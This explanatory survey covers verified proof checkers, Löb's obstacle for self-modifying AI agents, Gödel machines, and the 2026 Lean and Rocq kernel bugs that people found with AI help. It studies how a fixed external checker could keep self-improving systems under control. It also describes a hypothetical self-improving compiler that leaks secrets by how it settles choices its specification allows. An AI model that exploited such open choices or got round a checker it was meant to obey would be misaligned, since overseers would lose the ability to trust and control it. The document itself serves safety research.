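MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, contains a formal description of Rocq's logic, written in Rocq. Matthieu Sozeau and his co-workers used it to write a new proof checker and proved, also in Rocq, that the checker accepts exactly the proofs that the description allows. Their published version leaves out a few features, including Rocq's module system. They also had to assume that every calculation in the logic eventually stops. That assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so Gödel's theorem again rules out proving it inside Rocq. People still have to trust the logic's rules, because the result shows only that the checker follows them.

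Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean proofs, written in Lean by Mario Carneiro. In 2024, he reported that it could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and took 20% to 50% longer than Lean's usual kernel. Lean4Lean was then useful mainly as a second implementation. Carneiro had begun to formalize Lean's logic and prove that the checker follows it, but had not finished the proof.

Even a finished proof would need some assumption about the logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, starts from the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory remains consistent with infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals" added. These are infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory can't prove they exist. Many mathematicians are comfortable with them, but trusting Lean means relying on more than the axioms of ordinary set theory.

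### Chlipala's argument for repeated self-improvement

Milawa's developers had to prove something new for each of its eleven levels. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on verified compilers, argues that a single proof could be enough for a compiler to improve itself any number of times. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (2026), he imagines a compiler that repeatedly compiles itself to become faster or use less memory each time.

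A compiler is correct if every program it produces behaves only as the original program allows. The first version is *c*₀, and each later version *c*ₙ₊₁ is what *c*ₙ produces when it compiles itself. The argument that each version is correct uses induction on *n*.

1. Somebody proves that *c*₀ is correct.
2. Suppose that *c*ₙ is correct. Then *c*ₙ₊₁ behaves only as *c*ₙ allows, because a correct compiler produced it from *c*ₙ. Since *c*ₙ allows only correct translations, *c*ₙ₊₁ produces only correct translations too.

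Every version is therefore correct. The proof about *c*₀ may need a lot of programming language theory, but step 2 just applies the same theorem to one more program, the compiler itself.

Tests can't give this kind of guarantee. If each of 100 updates had an independent 1% chance of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one fault would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In Chlipala's argument, the risk doesn't grow with the number of versions, because they all depend on the same theorem. But if that theorem depends on a false description of the processor, the guarantee may fail for every version at once.

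The induction covers only limited kinds of self-improvement. If *c*₀ always gives the same output for the same program, every later version must give that output too, so the compiler may become faster but can never get better at optimizing other programs. To get better, it needs more than one permitted output for the same program. For example, it could search for good translations until a time limit runs out, so that a faster version would search further. If somebody adds a new optimization to the source by hand, the old theorem doesn't apply, and the new source needs its own proof.

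### Correct answers that leak secrets

The first of Chlipala's own hard cases is an email server whose specification leaves it free to list a user's messages in any order, so it can use whichever is quickest. But the server could also base the order on what is in the boss's inbox. If an employee has two messages, the server might put the older one first when the boss has received a certain letter and the newer one first otherwise. Both orders meet the specification, but the employee could learn from them whether the boss has received the letter, which is secret. Ten messages can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, enough to reveal more than 21 yes-or-no facts in a single list.

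A compiler's specification almost inevitably has this weakness, because any program has many correct translations and the specification must let the compiler choose among them to optimize. If a company runs one compiler for many customers, the compiler could choose among correct translations of one customer's program in a way that reveals another's source code. The induction would still hold, since every translation would be correct. One version could keep the source code private and the next could leak it, because a correct compiler may settle the open choices in its own code differently each time.

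Removing the choices isn't enough, because a program can leak information through side channels, which are effects other than its official output. Running time is the best-known example. Suppose a program always compares all eight letters of a typed password with the stored one. A compiler might produce a faster version that stops at the first wrong letter. It gives the same answers, so the usual correctness theorem allows the change. But an attacker who can measure the running time precisely can now find the password one letter at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. A compiler that repeatedly optimizes code for speed is likely to search for shortcuts of this kind.

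Including the total running time in the specification would stop this attack but not all timing attacks. Chlipala points out that two runs can take the same amount of time and still write to memory at different moments, which another program on the same machine may be able to observe. seL4's secrecy proof leaves out timing, and its developers write that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute".

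Chlipala's remedy is a specification in which people define a set of fully determined behaviors, each of which they know to be safe, and let the system choose one. The email server's options might include "newest first" and "alphabetical by sender" but no order that depends on another person's inbox. After choosing, the system has no freedom left to misuse, so in Chlipala's words it "gets to surprise us exactly once." He and his colleagues have used a similar method to prove that compilers do not introduce timing leaks. Each run of the compiler must settle on one determined behavior, and only information that need not be secret may influence it.

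If each new version in a loop of self-improvement may choose from the menu again, 100 versions can make 100 unexpected choices, and each choice could leak a little information. The rule against using secrets therefore has to apply to the choice itself in every version. People also have to be able to write the menu. Chlipala suggests one in which every item respects human rights but designs future factories differently. Nobody has a definition of respect for human rights comparable to the line of mathematics that can define a safe order for email.

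Chlipala presents all this as a research challenge. He asks for a compiler that can compile itself, uses large amounts of parallel computing to search for better programs, and comes with a proof that it meets its functional requirements and any others that turn out to matter, such as secrecy. CakeML can compile itself. CompCert can't, because it compiles C but is written in Coq's language. Fiat Cryptography, Chlipala's own project, includes a compiler for a language too limited to express the compiler itself.

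According to Chlipala, the verified compilers built so far do only fairly limited searches and make little use of parallel computing. He considers extensive search and parallelism important because engineers already rely on large searches to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models. Parallel search also makes the proof harder because, when many processes run at once, the result can depend on which finishes first. This brings back the uncontrolled choices that the menu was meant to remove.

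## What logic forbids: a theory cannot vouch for itself

The soundness proofs for HOL Light, Candle and Rocq's checker all needed an assumption from outside the logic in question. Two theorems explain why, and they also limit any system that must prove its successor safe before installing it.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Both results concern a theory *T* that meets two conditions. A program must be able to list *T*'s axioms, since otherwise no program could check *T*'s proofs. *T* must also contain enough arithmetic to describe what programs do. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, contains more than enough.

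A proof is a finite string of symbols, which one can encode as a number, so *T* can express statements about its own proofs. Write *T* ⊢ *A* when *T* proves *A*, and □*A* for the formula, inside *T*, that means "*T* has a proof of *A*". If this formula describes proofs in the standard way, three facts hold for all statements *A* and *B*:

1. If *T* ⊢ *A*, then *T* ⊢ □*A*.
2. *T* ⊢ □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*).
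3. *T* ⊢ □*A* → □□*A*.

The first means that whenever *T* proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable in *T*. The second means that *T* proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable in *T*, then so is B. The third is a version of the first that *T* itself can prove.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that if *T* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove that it is consistent:

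*T* ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1).

Löb's theorem (1955) is more general:

if *T* ⊢ □*A* → *A*, then *T* ⊢ *A*.

According to Löb's theorem, a theory *T* can prove "if *A* has a proof in *T*, then *A* is true" only for statements *A* that *T* can also prove, and for those the assurance adds nothing.

The proof uses a sentence that mentions its own provability, much as Thompson's altered compiler contained its own text. For any *A*, Gödel's method produces a sentence *L* for which *T* proves

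*L* ↔ (□*L* → *A*).

Now suppose that *T* ⊢ □*A* → *A*.

1. Applying facts 1 and 2 to the left-to-right half of the definition of *L* gives *T* ⊢ □*L* → (□□*L* → □*A*).
2. Fact 3 gives *T* ⊢ □*L* → □□*L*, so *T* ⊢ □*L* → □*A*.
3. With the supposition, *T* ⊢ □*L* → *A*.
4. That formula is equivalent to *L*, so *T* ⊢ *L*.
5. Fact 1 now gives *T* ⊢ □*L*, and step 3 then gives *T* ⊢ *A*.

Gödel's theorem is the case in which *A* is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that *T* is consistent. If *T* proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1.

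The reflection principle for *T* is the statement that whatever *T* proves is true, written □*A* → *A* for every *A*. If *T* could prove every instance of this, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so a consistent theory cannot prove its own reflection principle. This is no reason to think that *T* is unsound. Mathematicians who rely on Peano arithmetic generally accept its reflection principle too, but they need assumptions beyond Peano arithmetic to derive it.

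Many safety claims, such as "this program never reads outside its arrays", need less than full reflection. If that claim is false, some finite run of the program violates it, and *T* can prove step by step that this run happens. So if *T* also proved the claim, *T* would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore proves a "never" claim of this kind only if the claim is true. But Gödel's theorem prevents *T* from proving even its own consistency.

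### The obstacle for self-modifying agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to updates in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). "Tiling" refers to a repeating pattern, here an agent that approves a successor that works on the same principle. Their argument, slightly simplified, is as follows.

1. An agent carries out an action *a* only if it has found a proof in *T* of the statement safe(*a*).
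2. Its proposed successor follows the same rule and uses the same *T*.
3. Installing the successor is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that it is safe. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will consider, so it tries to prove a general statement: for every *a*, if the successor does *a*, then *a* is safe.
4. By examining the successor's code, the agent can prove that if the successor does *a*, then □safe(*a*).
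5. To get from there to the general statement, it needs □safe(*a*) → safe(*a*) for every *a*.
6. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this also proves safe(*a*) for every *a*, including the disastrous ones.

An agent whose theory is right about safety therefore can't approve its successor in this way, even if the successor is an exact copy.

The general statement in step 3 causes the problem. If the successor had only three possible actions, the agent could prove each one safe and would not need a reflection principle. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Weaver contrasts permission to take one particular action with permission to delegate. To delegate, the first agent has to affirm in advance every judgement the second might make.

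Real systems read proofs only up to some maximum length, which changes the problem. For any one statement *A* and limit *k*, *T* can prove that if *A* has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then *A* is true. It can do this by checking every string up to that length. If one is a proof of *A*, then *T* proves *A*, and if none is, the claim holds trivially. But this argument is impractically long for any useful *k*, and it has to be repeated for *k* + 1.

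A bounded form of Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch published in 2019, is an obstacle to any single argument that covers all large limits. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates it, suppose that *T* proves, for every *k* above some number, that a certain statement about *k* holds if it has a proof of at most *k* symbols. Then for all large enough *k*, the statement has a proof of at most *k* symbols. An agent that could vouch in general for its own proofs of limited length could therefore prove any action safe once the limit was large enough. Nobody knows how large the limit must be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of *A* can be than the proof of □*A* → *A*, and suggests that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would make it possible to calculate how much proof length to allow.

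### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Gödel Machines* describes the system's initial software, which includes a method for solving problems, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and a utility function, which defines what the machine should maximize. Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) adds that the software can contain a description of itself "without circularity".

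The proof searcher tries pairs of a program and a proof. When it finds a proof that letting the program rewrite the machine now would bring more utility than searching further, the machine makes the change, which may alter any part of the code. Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal because the machine must first prove that it would gain nothing by looking for a better one.

Löb's theorem doesn't affect some of these rewrites. To install a faster sorting routine, the machine has to prove something about sorting. *2006* allows even rewrites that destroy the proof searcher, and the theorem doesn't affect these either, because the resulting machine proves nothing. The difficulty arises when a rewrite is useful because it improves the proof searcher, which will find more useful rewrites later. The machine then has to prove that the rewrites its successor proves useful will be useful.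 If the successor uses the same axioms, this is a form of the reflection principle that those axioms can't prove. The machine can therefore approve an ordinary speed-up, or even a rewrite that ends its self-improvement, more easily than one that would help it keep improving.

Schmidhuber (2005) writes that these machines can modify themselves "without essential limits besides the limits of computability", but also that they must first prove each rewrite useful, which is a further limit. *Gödel Machines* includes this limit in the condition "provided the utility of such speed-ups is provable at all". In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he answers this concern by saying that if no provably useful rewrite exists, "then humans will not find one either."

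He is right about people who have to prove the benefit from the machine's own axioms. But someone who believes those axioms are consistent can use that belief as an extra premise, and may approve a rewrite that the machine can't. That person could also add the premise to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged theory, if consistent, still couldn't prove its own consistency.

### Weaker successors and stronger axioms

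One solution is to let each successor use a slightly weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus the reflection principle for *T*ₙ. An agent that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₉₈, and so on. After 100 updates, the agent uses *T*₀ and can't approve another proof-based successor in general terms.

A developer could avoid running out of updates in practice by starting from *T* with a billion as its subscript. The more serious problem is that no successor may adopt a stronger theory than its predecessor's, however good the reasons for it. Deductive strength doesn't have to decline, though. As *Paradoxes of rational agency* notes, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive strength.

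In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar instead strengthened the theory at the start. Their HOL4 tool lets a user who has shown that a statement is provable in higher-order logic conclude that the statement holds. To justify this step, they assumed a "large cardinal", an infinite size like those on which trust in Lean depends, and used it to build a model of the logic inside the logic. By assuming an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals, they extended the method to systems that replace themselves. Users have to believe these axioms without being able to test them, and the stronger theory still can't prove its own reflection principle.

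### Theories that escape the conditions

Some consistent theories prove their own consistency. Dan Willard constructed several, which avoid Gödel's theorem by containing too little arithmetic for it to apply. His best-known systems can't prove that every two numbers have a product, so the usual way of coding statements about proofs doesn't work in them. This is a serious limitation for a theory meant to reason about software, because even simple arguments about how much memory or time a program needs use multiplication freely. The consistency proofs also cover only certain styles of proof. And a theory's proof of its own consistency isn't evidence that it is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves that too.

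*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) drops a different condition, fact 3, so Löb's theorem no longer follows. It models an agent whose knowledge is always true but who does not always know whether it knows something. The model may suit people, who often can't say what they know. It is less useful for a system that works with formal proofs, because fact 3 then follows from how proof checking works, and a designer can't drop it.

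Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility will want to keep its own way of deciding. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise requires only approximate trust in a successor, over a limited period. An agent that reasons this way can approve an update without proving that its own reasoning is sound, but its approval is only as reliable as its probabilities. If it wrongly believed itself reliable, it would approve bad successors too.

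### One fixed checker outside the system

The agent can also avoid the obstacle by never trying to prove the general statement. Before the first update, people choose a theory *T*, a specification, and a checker for *T*'s proofs. They put the checker where no version of the system can alter or bypass it. Every action the specification covers, including every later update, needs its own proof, which the checker must accept before the system acts.

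To approve a successor, the agent now only has to prove that the successor's code sends every such action to the checker and waits for the result. Like step 4 of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument, this is a fact about code, and *T* can prove it without proving that any of its own theorems are true. Before the successor does *a*, it must supply an actual proof of safe(*a*). The system doesn't need the formula □safe(*a*) → safe(*a*), because a proof of safe(*a*) already establishes safe(*a*) in *T*.

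Somebody still has to infer "*a* is safe" from "*T* proves that *a* is safe". The people who installed the checker made that inference when they decided to rely on *T*. They may have good reasons, such as a proof in a stronger theory or decades in which mathematicians have found no contradiction, but the system never has to reproduce those reasons, and every update relies on the same decision.

The arrangement rests on several assumptions about the checker:

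- *T* is consistent. For claims that go beyond the "never" kind, *T* must also be right about those claims. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, provided that Peano arithmetic is. It nevertheless proves that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will one day succeed, which is false.
- The checker accepts only valid proofs in *T*, and so does the machine code that actually runs.
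- No successor can change the checker, the specification or the connection between the checker and the system's actions. Weaver mentions a similar restriction on which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite.
- The specification covers all the actions that could do serious harm.

None of this can come from the checker itself. The system also rejects safe updates when it can't find a proof for them, and it can't justify strengthening *T* on its own. It can replace the checker with a faster one that accepts nothing the old one would reject, as Milawa did. For any change beyond that, people have to supply an argument from outside the system.

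### Rice's theorem is a different limit

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* rightly treats Löb's theorem and undecidability as separate obstacles, though writers on AI safety sometimes cite them together as if they were one objection. Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

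Suppose a verifier could always tell whether a program ever prints a certain password. Given any program *M*, one could write a new program that runs *M* silently and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when *M* finishes, so the verifier could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always answers and is both sound and complete. It allows one that always answers, never accepts an unsafe program, and rejects some safe ones. The Linux eBPF verifier is designed to work this way. Löb's theorem, by contrast, applies even if the agent only ever judges one successor and that successor is an exact copy.

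Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show what a troublesome update could look like. They call the procedure that accepts or rejects updates a gate, and give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on the input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. The current version scores 0. The proposed update runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

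- if the gate accepts it, it outputs 0, so accepting it was a mistake
- if the gate rejects it, it outputs 1, so the gate has turned down a real improvement

No gate can judge this update correctly, but rejecting it only means missing one improvement. Moser and colleagues describe their theorem as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their proof constructs the update that the gate misjudges. They extend the theorem to randomized gates whose chance of a wrong answer is at most one third, and to programs that only have to find one good update in a list. They checked the main theorems in Lean.

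Moser and colleagues also show how to restore both guarantees. If the gate considers a finite list of updates and scores each on what it does in a fixed number of steps, it can run them all. The contrary update no longer works, because it runs out of steps before it can finish simulating the gate. But the guarantees then apply only to the bounded score. The paper constructs a chain of updates in which the bounded score rises every time while the true score falls.

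Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and a verifier could in principle check every possible state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, so in practice a verifier still needs a proof or must accept less than certainty.

### Two results on self-modification from 2026

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that verified safety cannot persist through open-ended self-modification. In the paper's model, a fixed rule turns each program into its successor. The rule can be any computable one whose effect depends only on what the program computes, as long as it makes at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and its successor must be unsafe too. The main theorem states that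 no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. This is Rice's theorem applied to that property.

The paper's theorem covers both safe and unsafe programs, and the whole difficulty may lie in telling them apart. It therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that, even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether its successor will be. Nor does it support the inference that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can have lasting certificates. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule produces a successor that can answer only the input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the next one won't be.

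A different rule does give the result. Suppose a program counts as safe if it outputs 0 on input 0. Its successor, when given input 0, runs the old program on input 1 and outputs 0 if that run finishes. The successor gives no answer on other inputs. A safe program then has a safe successor exactly when the old program finishes on input 1, which no algorithm can decide in general.

So for some rules the question remains undecidable even when the current version is known to be safe. But "undecidable" means that no single method works for all programs, and there may still be a proof for a particular program. For example, if each update adds an entry to a program's table of answers and never changes the answer to 0, the function it computes keeps changing forever, but a one-line induction proves that the program stays safe.

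Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by other AI systems leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor able to judge a general system must be just as powerful and therefore just as hard to verify. That would be true if the supervisor had to work out on its own whether the system was safe, but a proof checker only has to check a proof, and whoever supplies the proof has already done the harder work of finding it.

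The paper accepts that the theorem need not apply when the system may make only a small, fixed set of changes. It also discusses requiring proofs, which would block safe actions whose proofs are too long and halt the system while each new version is checked.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, asks whether self-modification of this restricted kind makes it harder to verify which tasks a system can solve. In Lu's setup, every modified version has to pass the same admission test, and one fixed program interprets all the final checks. Common polynomial limits apply to the size of each version, the length of its history and the time for each check.

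In the simplest case, allowing self-modification leaves a problem in the same complexity class. Suppose a task counts as solved if there is a certificate that a quick check accepts. With self-modification, it counts as solved if there is a permitted history of changes, a resulting version, and a certificate that this version's check accepts. All three are strings of limited length, so one can join them into a single longer certificate.

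The two papers don't contradict each other, because they start from different premises.

| | Gumbau Mezquita | Lu |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Any computable rule of the kind described | Only versions that pass one fixed admission test |
| Resources | Unlimited | Common polynomial limits |
| Who checks | Supervisors that also modify themselves | The same interpreter for every version |
| Soundness of new versions | An algorithm has to decide whether safety persists | Assumed for every admitted version |
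| Question | Will the next version still be safe? | Does verification become a harder kind of problem? |

Lu's most important assumption is soundness, meaning that no admitted version's check ever accepts a wrong answer. Under Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, no algorithm can decide this kind of property for arbitrary programs. Lu acknowledges that soundness is "an additional proof obligation" and that inspecting a candidate's syntax can't discharge it. Resource limits don't discharge it either, since a small, fast check can still be wrong.

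Designers can meet the obligation by using the same final check for every version. One proof that this check is sound then covers all versions, even if the system changes how it searches for answers.

In Lu's experiment on repairing small logic programs, each program had eight inputs and seven operators, and a checker compared each proposed repair with the target on all 256 possible input combinations. A search that proposed repairs blindly needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average, while one that learned from its failed attempts needed about 10. Both could solve the same 2,187 tasks. When Lu allowed changes to only four of the seven operators, the number of solvable tasks fell to 81, and no improvement in the search could raise it. An agent that had invented the better search itself would have made over a thousand fewer calls per task, but the checker would still have rejected any wrong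 repair.

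## Independent checkers and the kernel bugs of 2026

A fixed checker outside the system protects later updates only if it never accepts an invalid proof. In 2026, people found ways to make the kernels of Lean and Rocq accept proofs of false statements, often with help from AI models. The obvious remedy is to run a second checker, written by someone else in another programming language. How much this helps depends on how often both checkers accept the same invalid proof.

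### When two checkers fail together

Two verifiers are statistically independent if learning that one has wrongly accepted a bad proof doesn't change the chance that the other will accept it too. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances. If each wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, both do so with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million bad proofs.

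Now suppose that 5% of each checker's failures have a common cause that fools the other checker as well, and that the other 95% remain independent. The probability that both fail becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about 50 in a million. The second checker still makes a wrong acceptance about 20 times rarer, but with independent failures it would have been 1,000 times rarer.

Failures can coincide even if the checkers have no code in common, because some bad proofs are harder to recognize than others. Suppose that one bad proof in 100 is hard, and that each checker accepts a tenth of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each checker's overall rate is still one in 1,000. But even if they fail independently on the hard proofs, both accept

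0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of all bad proofs, or 100 in a million.

The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and every program was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds.

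These were student programs for a single problem, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to proof checkers. The experiment does show that separate authors are not enough to make failures independent.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, one of the developers of the verified proof assistant Candle, published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no steps marked as unproved. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted the proof.

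The proof was worthless because it exploited a bug in each checker. A forum post by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from the account by Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project.

Lean's bug was in its handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its values. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel translates a nested definition into a simpler auxiliary one and checks that. The translation could drop parts of the original, which the kernel then never checked. Someone could put a meaningless expression in one of those parts and derive a contradiction from it. Since anything follows from a contradiction,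 Kumar could also have "proved" the conjecture true.

Lean's front end, which translates source text into the kernel's language, would have caught the bad expression. So only a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel could trigger the bug.

nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a name in one kind of expression. The expression hidden in Kumar's file was of exactly that kind. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a fix came out a week before anyone reported Lean's, so the file fooled only a slightly outdated nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggests that both bugs came to light at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

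On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that is false by definition, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it that day. In the release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), they warned that the bug worked even against comparator, their recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, and urged people who also use nanoda to update it.

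De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since fooling both kernels took two distinct bugs. A second kernel does make an attack harder, but the one-in-a-million calculation assumed that nobody chooses a proof with the checkers in mind. If an attacker finds one file that triggers a bug in each checker, both will accept it every time, however rarely each fails on ordinary proofs. In this case, one file exploited two unrelated bugs.

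With a second checker, an attacker must therefore find a second bug and a way to combine it with the first. This gets easier as AI models get better at finding bugs. In diverse double-compiling, the tester can keep the second compiler secret until the attacker has acted. nanoda offers no such protection because anyone can download it and privately test a false proof against it.

### Other bugs found in 2026

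People working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood that Rocq's kernel accepted. Lean's developers fixed a series of soundness bugs over the summer. The table covers the bugs that had their own release or could affect users of comparator.

| Lean release | What went wrong | Who found it | Could comparator and nanoda together stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Stray variables in one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, and so could comparator alone |
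| 4.32.2, 28 July | Unchecked parts of nested inductive types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Only with an up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Failure to recognize some types as logical statements | – | Yes |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Results of comparisons that depended on earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Yes |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | A missing check on whether something was a logical statement | The same | No, nanoda accepted the false proof too |
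| 4.34.0, 14 September | An overflowing counter in Lean's runtime | The same | Yes |

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that Hulin's bug worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, where such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Only two of the twelve kernel changes in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) fix soundness bugs that could affect comparator users, and one of those is the Collatz bug. Most of the others make the kernel stricter without fixing a known way to prove something false.

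The three bugs described in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) can only be triggered by a deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone who checks a stranger's proofs, but hardly to a mathematician who only checks their own. The second is the kind of shared failure that Knight and Leveson observed, because two separately written kernels accepted the same false proof. Lean4Lean is a checker based on the official kernel but probably doesn't have this bug, so a checker doesn't necessarily inherit the bugs of the kernel it is based on.

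The third bug, like the overflow found while testing lean-zip, was in Lean's runtime. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each piece of data, and it stored that count in 32 bits. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a file could push the count past its maximum, corrupt the data and get the official kernel to accept a proof of False. Unlike the lean-zip overflow, this bug could threaten theorems, because the official kernel runs on the same runtime. nanoda doesn't use that runtime, so it was safe. The same release also requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases. The kernel's few thousand lines of code don't include the runtime or GMP.

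In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a flaw that was outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For extremely large positions, the function's mathematical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Trail of Bits evaluated the function both ways to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction.

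The kernel worked correctly. The proof used an optional feature that makes Lean run compiled code and accept the result, and Lean records each such result as an extra axiom. Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean would have revealed it. Using this feature adds the compiler to the trusted computing base, as the lean-zip case did for a different claim. Lean's developers fixed the memory error within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

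### What happens to theorems already checked

A bug in a checker could have let it accept an invalid proof, but does not make the theorems checked with it false. Valid proofs remain valid, and people can run the fixed version on old proofs. If a proof then fails, the theorem needs a new proof, though it may still be true.

Checking a whole library is quick in Lean. All the definitions and proofs in the Mathlib library take up 5.9 GB when exported as plain data. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, version 4.35.0 of the official kernel, which includes the summer's fixes, accepts the whole library in about 34 minutes. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists several other checkers that accept it, the fastest in 63 seconds.

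Software updates are less forgiving, because by the time a recheck exposes a bad one, it has already been running.

### What each defence removes from trust

Lean lets users write programs that run while it reads their files. Mathematicians can use these programs to define their own notation, but such a program can also change what the word "theorem" does, or tamper with the copy of Lean that is checking it. Comparator keeps these programs away from the kernel. It builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach on the machine. A second program writes the finished definitions and proofs to a plain data file, and the kernel checks this file in a separate process. Comparator also compares the proved statement with a trusted copy, so nobody can pass off an easier theorem under the same name.

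Reservoir's *Comparator* lists nanoda as an optional addition. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* describes a tool for marking homework that runs students' proofs through comparator instead of relying on its own analysis of them.

Comparator removes the submitter's programs from the trusted computing base, along with the part of Lean that turns source text into a proof. The kernel, the sandbox, the exporter and the trusted statement of the theorem remain in it. This is why comparator stopped Hulin's bug but not the Collatz bug, which survived in the exported file.

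The Lean Kernel Arena is a website that tests many checkers on the same files. Some files contain valid proofs and others invalid ones, and the site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. In February 2026 Breitner reported in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) that the site had five separate checkers, and many more have joined since. In a June talk, one of Lean's developers argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. A developer who requires several of these checkers to agree no longer has to trust any single one, but still has to trust that they won't all accept the same invalid proof.

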